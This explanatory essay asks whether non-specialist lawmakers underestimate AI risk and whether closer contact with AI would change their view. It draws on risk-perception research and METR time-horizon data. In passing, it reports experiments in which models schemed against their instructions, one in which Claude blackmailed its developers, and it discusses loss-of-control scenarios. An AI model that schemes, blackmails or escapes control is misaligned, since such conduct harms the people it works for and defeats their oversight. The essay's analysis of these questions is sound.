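# How Non-Specialist Leaders Understand AI Risk, and Whether Closer Contact with the Technology Changes Their View

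## The claim and the terms it depends on

Legislators, ministers, officials, executives and board members now make important decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), usually without technical training in it. Many people who work on advanced AI say that these non-specialist leaders underestimate its dangers and would worry more if they knew the technology better. Others reply that the leaders are already worried, that the specialists worry too much, or that such worry has little to do with technical knowledge.

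Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor at the advocacy group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies on the risks of AI. One parliamentary staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says this view is relatively common and attributes it to limited experience with the tools.

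OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of OpenAI's main competitors, also signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader of Meta signed. The signatories listed under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress, so they were not all from the technical field.

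The contrast between the staffer and Altman is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. The staffer was judging a product on sale, while the signatories were warning about future systems, so they could both be right. The staffer's opinion of a recipe also doesn't show what the staffer thought about extinction.

### Three claims in one

The complaint that politicians have not grasped the danger is familiar by now. The headline of the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) is a typical version, from a press release for a paper by leading AI scientists. In the fuller form, where closer contact would change leaders' minds, it combines three statements:

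1. Leaders underestimate AI risk.
2. Their distance from the technology is the cause.
3. Immersion in the technology corrects the error.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. Leaders may not underestimate the risk. In September 2026, after insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, the reporter Andrew Solender described alarm spreading through the US Congress and quoted a House Democrat who wanted urgent action (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). One episode in Congress does not show what the typical leader thinks, but it does show that the claim that leaders underestimate the risk needs evidence.

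Even if leaders do underestimate AI risk, their distance from the technology may have little to do with it. A parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company built something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. That is a belief about corporate boards, and spending more time with a chatbot would not test it. Short staffing, lobbying and more immediate problems could also lead someone who understood AI well to the same low estimate.

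Even if distance from the technology is to blame, closer contact might not help. A minister who uses a chatbot every day may become most familiar with its mistakes and worry less. Another who hears a persuasive advocate may worry more without learning anything true. An observer who saw only the change in worry could not tell whether a minister had learned something or merely been persuaded.

### What the warnings are about

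Engineers write the instructions for ordinary software, and when a program goes wrong, someone can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from training instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Later, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't.

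The training target captures only part of what developers intend. A model may learn to predict the next word, for example, when its developers want an accurate and helpful product. The trained model also consists of billions or trillions of numbers, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. The slogan García Martínez gives lawmakers, "AI is grown, not built", overstates the point a little, because developers choose the data and the rewards and surround the model with filters and other conventional software. But they cannot give a firm, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must give assurances of this kind.

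Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that even irreversible cases would vary in severity and need not end in extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where a system undermines it. Under the stricter definition, a model that breaks out of a test and hacks a company has not produced a loss of control if its developer can stop it at tolerable cost.

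Loss of control is one way AI might cause harm, while two other terms describe the size of the harm. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe with an AI-designed pathogen even if every AI system remained under human control.

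Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the concept is meaningful and that superintelligence is possible. Industry leaders describe it as near. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A leader who is unmoved by the word may not know about this debate, or may have read it and agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor.

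### Three measures of risk perception

Risk perception is a person's judgement of a danger. Researchers measure it as an estimated probability, a degree of worry, or a priority relative to other problems, and these measures may not agree.

A minister might put the probability of human extinction from AI this century at 5% but seldom think about it, because hospitals take up most of her week and no constituent has ever raised the matter. When the cabinet ranks long-term threats, she would still argue for putting AI near the top, because 5% of eight billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million. She would appear unconcerned in a survey about daily worry, but in a survey about priorities she would appear to agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which is about priority and gives no probability.

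Actual poll answers show the same mismatch. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled US adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, while 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. The mismatch can also run the other way. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of US voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their two top issues.

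Priority is the hardest of the three to interpret because it depends not only on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, but also on what else they think a government could be doing and whether they think action would help. Of the Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement, 36% found other priorities more important, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*. Someone could give that answer with almost any estimate of the probability, and a person's estimate is just as hard to infer when they treat the risk as a high priority. US senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in December 2026 and plans to reintroduce a bill banning superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Yet he acknowledged that his critics might be right and said he would rather take precautions.

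### Four kinds of immersion

Technical immersion means sustained contact with AI. People get it by using the tools, watching demonstrations, studying the arguments, or working in the field. They learn something different from each.

People who use an AI tool learn how it handles the tasks they bring to it, such as finding recipes. In a demonstration, someone else picks the task, which can reveal abilities the viewer would never have looked for but also lets the presenter choose what will impress. García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys the coming change better than any polished pitch. She may be right about the gut reaction, but a backflip doesn't show whether people could shut the robot down.

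Studying the arguments means working through the case for and against the danger, including experiments such as those in which models schemed against their instructions. A peer with no technical background could do this in a library, since it takes more patience than programming skill. Working in the field means spending years building or researching AI. People who do this gain knowledge, but they also have colleagues, a salary and whatever interest drew them in. A difference in worry between insiders and outsiders may therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins the field and would exist even if working there changed nobody's view.

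Working closely with AI does not guarantee familiarity with the arguments about its risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many of them, though highly skilled at machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety.

### Who the experts are, and what a leader could underestimate

That finding makes the word "expert" ambiguous. It may mean an AI researcher, who does technical research on any topic in AI, or an AI safety researcher, who belongs to the small part of the profession that studies how to prevent harmful behaviour by advanced AI. Journalists often call company executives experts, and these executives have inside information and a commercial stake. Some studies use forecasters, who are skilled at assigning probabilities to many kinds of events.

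These people give different answers, often to different questions. The figures below come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the risks; *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic analysis whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of disaster; Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*; and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology.

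| Who | Estimate | Of what, by when | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 14.4% (mean) | Extinction, within 100 years | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| AI experts, 2022 forecasting tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | AI as Normal Technology |
| "Superforecasters", same tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | AI as Normal Technology |
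| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | About 3% (part of a 5% mean for all causes) | Extinction or near-extinction, by 2100 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction, within a decade | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no date | Axios |

Saying that someone underestimates a quantity requires knowing the right value, or at least having an agreed way to find it. Extinction risk has no agreed benchmark. The invented minister's 5% is about thirteen times the superforecasters' median and about a third of the researchers' mean, so whether she underestimates the risk depends on which figure is the benchmark.

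Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and estimates vary widely. Among the tournament's AI experts, the 25th percentile estimate was 0.25% and the 75th was 12%.

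A forecaster could exaggerate rare disasters indefinitely without their track record revealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that. For the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

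*The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability is available but argues that governments should still give weight to knowledgeable people's subjective estimates when setting priorities. The disagreement is about whether a guess with no method behind it can justify costly policy. The sceptical argument also applies to both sides of the dispute over "underestimating". If nobody can verify either 10% or 0.38%, a critic who calls the specialists' fears exaggerated lacks a benchmark just as much as a specialist who calls ministers complacent.

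Researchers can still measure the gap between leaders and a named group of experts on the same question, without calling it an error. They can also test leaders on factual questions, such as whether programmers write a model's behaviour by hand or what current systems can do. The staffer's remark about recipes was a factual error of this kind, but correcting it would not settle how much danger AI poses.

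### The competing views

People who press the claim believe that anyone who looks closely can see the danger. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), expects superintelligence built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong". Narayanan and Kapoor think that a close look at how technologies spread through society supports a calmer view. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks takeover fears are overblown and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Other sceptics say that talk of doomsday draws attention from present harms and invites rules that favour the largest companies. Some suspect that the warnings are a sales tactic, and the Los Angeles Times had already asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the extinction statement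 was a marketing ploy. President Donald Trump puts winning the AI race against China first, a priority that leaders with quite different estimates of the risk could defend.

The journalist Alan Rusbridger agrees that politicians are out of their depth. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, he argues that the technology is moving too fast even for the people who build it. If he is right, closer contact with those people is less likely to help leaders, because the builders do not fully understand the technology either.

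## How experts and lay people judged risk before AI

Psychologists compared experts' and lay people's views of dangerous technologies long before anyone surveyed either group about AI. They usually found that experts saw less danger than the public did. If the claim about leaders is right, the opposite should hold for AI, and the people who know the most about it should be the most worried.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

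Cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. To try to find out why, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*How safe is safe enough?*, 1978) had people rate a list of hazards on numerical scales. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm.

The respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged each item's benefits to society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. The second group put the items in order of risk, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got a 20. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to become, if at all, before its risk was acceptable.

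Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can protect a person, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

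Ratings on some of these scales rise and fall together. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 US adults in 2013 and published the correlations between scales in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Hazards that seemed unknown to the people exposed also tended to seem unknown to science (0.85), and hazards that people dreaded tended to seem likely to kill (0.75). Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could produce these correlations. It gives each scale a number for how closely it follows each dimension, and gives each hazard a score on every dimension. A researcher can then plot all 30 hazards on two axes instead of nine.

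Fischhoff and colleagues named their two axes dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread risk seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level. Hazards high in unknown risk seem new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The traits that make up each axis vary a little between studies, and later researchers found that lack of control belonged with dread.

Nuclear power shows how the scheme works. These are its average ratings in the 2013 repeat, with motor vehicles for comparison:

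| Scale, 1 to 7 (7 = the quality named) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 2.99 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 3.19 |
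| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 4.16 |

Respondents rated nuclear power the most involuntary, least controllable, newest, most dreaded and most likely to be fatal of the 30 items. But they thought scientists understood its risks fairly well, about as well as those of the average item.

Slovic and his colleagues also gave the list of 30 to college students, to members of the Active Club (business and professional people who do community service) and to 15 experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts 20th. The experts saw X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power as riskier than the lay groups did.

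The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each hazard kills in a year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups' ratings. Paul Slovic and his colleagues concluded that most experts take "risk" to mean something like yearly deaths, while lay people do not. Someone who ranks nuclear power first may know how few people it kills in a normal year and be thinking about the worst possible year. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which presented this research in *Science*, warned that well-intended policies may fail if the people making them do not understand how others think about risk.

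Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people ranked hazards by risk in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83. But the link between how risky a hazard seemed and how much people wanted its risk reduced had weakened. In 1978, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of respondents. By 2013, they were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. Handguns ranked highest for risk, yet on average people rated the current level of risk from handguns as about acceptable. A leader who comes to see AI as more dangerous may likewise not want to do more about it.

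### Do experts see less risk, or see it more accurately?

Later studies compared lay people with toxicologists, computer scientists, nuclear scientists and aquatic scientists. The experts generally saw less risk, according to a review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. But managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production saw its hazards much as the public did, and students rated countries' political risk much as professional analysts did.

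Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from lay people, let alone more accurately, as many people had concluded. Only one of the nine, the study with 15 experts, both found a gap between experts and the public and checked the answers against real outcomes. Wright and colleagues doubt that those 15 could have had real knowledge of everything from mountain climbing to spray cans. The lay groups also didn't know that the researchers would compare their answers with death rates. The result also doesn't fit the usual pattern, because the experts rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than any of the lay groups did.

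Another weakness of the later studies is that experts differ from the public in sex, age and education, which are all related to how people judge risk. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a comparison of views on the millennium bug, the software fault that people feared would disrupt computers in the year 2000. In that comparison, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay group, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. The experts were also ten years younger on average. Men tend to rate hazards lower than women do in surveys of this kind, so a group that is almost all men may seem calmer regardless of how much its members know about computers.

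Thomson and colleagues tried to remove this problem by comparing 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were men who had attended the same academy and aviation school. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. Both groups rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk).

The pilots gave significantly lower ratings to five of the 13 incidents. For example, they rated electrical failure at 29.6, compared with the trainees' 49.8, and lightning strikes at 48.5, compared with 68.9. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other eight. The pilots' ratings also followed the true frequencies more closely, and four of the five incidents they rated lower were among the rarest. So experience may well have made them calmer and more accurate. But the pilots were also about 11 years older, and anyone who found flying too frightening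 may have left before reaching 2,000 hours. Pilots with more hours also chose riskier options in hypothetical scenarios, which Thomson and colleagues think could be a sign of overconfidence.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, compared life insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess the risk of death, with university students. The underwriters were no better than the students at directly estimating how likely various causes of death were, and both groups guessed too high. The underwriters were better at judging how many times deadlier one cause was than another, but both groups underestimated the differences.

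Wright and colleagues' explanation is that some tasks are "learnable" and others are not. Weather forecasters make a prediction, see whether it rains, and try again the next day. When they say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. An underwriter, though, might wait 20 years to find out that a policy was a mistake, and senior underwriters grade trainees on how closely the trainees' judgements match their own. Contact with a subject also isn't enough to make people good at judging it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but a study found them no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention.

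The pilots fall between these cases. Helicopter accidents are rare, but a committee investigates each one and sends a report to every unit, so pilots can learn from accidents they were not in. No such reports exist for a hazard that has never occurred. Wright and colleagues suspect that experts' estimates of rare hazards will often be no better than anyone else's. They cite "mad cow disease" in the early 1990s, when scientists predicted human infections poorly and UK politicians selectively quoted the predictions to reassure the public.

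Wright and Rowe were testing their own criticism in the underwriter study, and evidence from a handful of professions can't show how experts in general compare with the public. But the research gives little reason to assume that a group is better informed because it worries less, or more, than the other.

### The deficit model

According to the deficit model, people disagree with scientists about a risk because they lack scientific knowledge, and teaching them the science would lead them to agree. Officials and scientists have often explained public mistrust of new technologies this way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) call this explanation flawed.

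The deficit model can predict either too much fear or too little. Supporters of nuclear power used it to explain why the public worried more than engineers did, and it was also supposed to explain why the public worried less about climate change than climate scientists did. The claim that leaders would fear AI more if they understood it better has the same form as the climate argument.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 US adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity. They also answered standard questions on basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 mathematical word problems.

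Another set of questions measured respondents' values. Kahan and colleagues call people "hierarchical individualists" if they accept authority based on social rank and dislike collective interference in individual choices. "Egalitarian communitarians" favour less inequality and more collective provision. If ignorance causes people to underestimate climate change, those who know more science should worry more, and the two groups' views should converge as their knowledge increases.

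Kahan and colleagues found that concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy rose (a correlation of −0.05) and as numeracy rose (−0.09). The difference between cultural groups was far larger: hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. People with higher combined scores for science literacy and numeracy worried slightly more if they were egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and slightly less if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the groups was widest among the highest scorers. The same pattern appeared for nuclear power.

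They think this happens because a person's belief about the climate has almost no effect on the climate but can lose them friends. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming might become less popular with his colleagues. Someone who is good at science is better at finding evidence for what their group already believes and at explaining away the rest. The political scientist Arthur Lupia went further in Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, saying that some highly literate critics listen to experts only to think of counterarguments.

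The correlations within each group are small. Among hierarchical individualists, a correlation of −0.12 means scientific skill accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern. The study is therefore stronger evidence that general scientific knowledge barely affects concern than evidence that it drives people apart. The questions also covered basic physics and biology, and Kahan and colleagues did not teach anyone about the climate. They say experiments should test their explanation. A leader who spent a month studying climate science, or AI, might respond differently from someone who did well on a general science quiz.

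It is also unclear how well the explanation fits leaders. A minister's belief about a risk can change what a country does, so being wrong has worse consequences than it does for the refinery worker. But a minister also depends on a party, which may punish an opinion it dislikes more severely than colleagues at a refinery would.

Even specialists with the same training disagree about risk. Researchers who surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology found large differences between toxicologists and the public over chemical risks, but also differences among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the differences among toxicologists. Employers may have influenced their staff, or people with different views may have chosen different employers.

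### Makers, managers and outsiders

Sociologists of science have made finer distinctions than the one between experts and everyone else. They asked how certain people were about a technology rather than how much they feared it.

In the 1970s Harry Collins studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Those running the experiments knew how much their results depended on judgement, skill and trust in one another's equipment. People further away saw the published result but not the arguments behind it, and found it more convincing. Collins summed this up as "distance lends enchantment", meaning that knowledge looks more certain the further someone is from where scientists produce it.

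*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, describes a more complicated pattern. Nobody could directly test how close to its target a missile would land in a war, so engineers inferred it from test flights along peacetime ranges and from tests of individual components. Doubt was high among the people who did this work, who knew which assumptions they had made, and among people who opposed the missile programme or supported a rival weapon. Managers and officers who were committed to the programme but did not produce the accuracy figures tended to take them at face value.

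In the same book, MacKenzie named this pattern the certainty trough, after the shape of the curve when doubt is plotted against distance from the makers. Doubt is high among the makers themselves, dips among committed people one step removed, and rises again among people further away. He also used the name as the title of a later chapter (1998).

| | Makers | Managers and committed users | Outsiders |
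|---|---|---|---|
| Distance lends enchantment | Most doubt | Less doubt | Least doubt |
| Certainty trough | High doubt | Least doubt | High doubt, if they oppose the technology or favour a rival |

Collins and MacKenzie agree about makers and managers. They differ about outsiders because Collins was thinking of people who trust the science, while MacKenzie included people with a reason to distrust it. An indifferent outsider has no clear place on MacKenzie's curve. He sketched the curve from a pattern he saw in one history and measured neither axis, so it can suggest where to look for doubt but can't be used to predict how much there will be.

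A student paper from MIT OpenCourseWare recounts how people used doubt about missile accuracy to argue for different policies: manned bombers, cancelling the MX missile and bigger warheads.

### What this predicts for AI

The psychometric account predicts different reactions to AI depending on what people have in mind. A superintelligence that escapes human control would score near the top on almost every trait that makes nuclear power frightening. It would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable, poorly understood and capable of killing large numbers of people at once, so lay people should dread it. The staffer who dismissed ChatGPT as a source of recipes was judging a voluntary and increasingly familiar product, closer to a home appliance, and home appliances had one of the lowest scores for perceived risk in 2013.

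Lay people usually worry more about nuclear power than experts do. If leaders think about advanced AI in the same way, they should worry more about it than AI researchers do. The claim that they worry less reverses this pattern. Some surveys of AI do fit the pattern, though. For example, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found in *Misalignments in AI Perception* that academic AI experts saw less risk than the German public.

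If experts worried more than lay people about AI, it would not be the first such case. Health experts worry more than the public about smoking and obesity, Slovic's experts saw more danger in X-rays than lay people did, and climate scientists thought the public took climate change too lightly. Smoking, obesity and X-rays are familiar and do their damage slowly, and climate change feels remote. Leaders might underestimate AI for similar reasons if they think of it as an office tool that gradually improves. This argument is weaker for leaders who already have human extinction in mind.

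The certainty trough partly supports the claim, but only for some leaders. A minister whose economic plan depends on AI, or an executive who has bought it for the whole company, is committed to the technology but one step removed from its makers. MacKenzie would expect such people to have fewer doubts than the engineers. A legislator who already distrusts the AI companies would be on the far side of the trough, with many doubts and perhaps little knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues apply the idea to AI and conclude that people should be sceptical of anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. That would include chief executives who warn about extinction as well as those who promise prosperity.

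Doubts about AI can make the people who build it more worried or less. An engineer who doubts that anyone can reliably control a powerful model has reason to fear it, but one who sees the same model fail at simple tasks may doubt that it will ever be powerful enough to need controlling. A leader who spent a year beside one of these engineers would probably come away less certain, but could become more or less worried depending on which doubts they heard.

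The older research also does not show that the engineers' estimates of extinction risk are the right ones to copy. AI researchers have good conditions for learning to judge whether a model can write working code, because they get quick and frequent feedback on it, but nobody has had any feedback on whether AI causes human extinction.

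## The view that distance from the technology hides the risk

Kahan and colleagues measured people's general knowledge of science, but people who think that distance hides the risk of AI have more specific knowledge in mind. They say that many leaders do not know what the best models can do, how quickly the models improve or where their behaviour comes from, and that leaders' offices have little time to find out. A leader could be well informed on one of these points but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

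### Light use

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in her first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI. They mostly knew it from occasionally using a tool such as ChatGPT for simple tasks, like getting help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the wider debate.

On this view, people who have used AI only lightly judge warnings about it by the wrong example. A member who has only seen a chatbot write a mediocre recipe hears that AI might escape human control, pictures that chatbot escaping, and finds the idea silly. García Martínez quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who sympathises with people who see AI-generated junk on Facebook and wonder how AI could take over the world. ChatGPT often surprised members who asked it for a speech in their own style, but she doubts that even this gave them a sense of what more powerful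 AI would be like.

The 80–85% figure is an observation by ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has a stronger case for more briefings if lawmakers know little. García Martínez did not test anyone's knowledge or define "somewhat familiar". Her sample could also be skewed in either direction. She first looked for members with an interest in AI, who probably knew more than their colleagues, but members who already knew the subject well had less reason to accept an introductory briefing.

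Stories from the United States are similar. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In February 2025, the advocate met a member of the House of Representatives who didn't know that people can't tell how a language model works just by inspecting it. Two months later, the director of a congressional district office asked for materials explaining what a data centre is. Advocates are likely to remember and repeat their most surprising meetings, so these stories don't show what a typical office knew.

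Other members of Congress were much better informed by that summer. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing of a House committee that deals with China. Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether the world might then have to contain an independent one. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers. Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Staff or witnesses may have suggested some of these questions, but someone in those offices had read about AI in more depth.

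Dusty Johnson told the same hearing that he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". People who make the claim would predict that effect. But Johnson was guessing at his colleagues' feelings, and the members had listened to arguments, which doesn't require using the technology.

### Impressions that go out of date

A leader who once tested AI carefully may still have an old result in mind. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, told policymakers that until about a decade ago it was easy to name simple things people could do and AI could not, such as identifying an object in a picture. Those limits lasted for years, but he argues that AI now has few limits stable enough for a government to plan around. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, add that people get used to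 new abilities so quickly that they struggle to judge the rate of change.

The best-known attempt to measure that rate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is how long professionals take to do tasks that the curve gives the model a 50% chance of completing.

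A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. It doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, wrongly told readers that the chart shows how long AI can stay on task before making mistakes. Its figure for the best systems, nearly an hour, was also out of date, because the newsletter was reviewing 2025 and GPT-5's horizon passed two hours that year.

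From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or three doublings a year. At that rate, if a minister tried the best model available a year ago and found that it could handle software work that takes a person an hour, today's best model could handle work that takes eight hours. The minister's impression would be wrong by a factor of eight after one year and 64 after two. With a doubling time of seven months, it would be wrong by a factor of only about 3.3 after one year.

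*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's horizon estimates for several models. The last column below shows how many times longer Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is than each of theirs.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 30 seconds | 1,440 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 180 times |
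| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 18 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |

A parliamentarian who tried ChatGPT only in its first weeks would have the first row in mind. The multiples are rough because METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, someone relying on a year-old impression of AI would underestimate the length of tasks it can finish by a factor of about ten.

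### How much the factor of eight means

The long tasks that produce these figures are the hardest to measure. Most of the human completion times in the November update are estimates, according to Faisal. Back in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

A task eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

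Critics object to METR's tasks, the people it timed and its 50% pass mark. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived, partly because a computer has to be able to score them, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a model is reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's horizon at about 4 hours for an 80% success rate.

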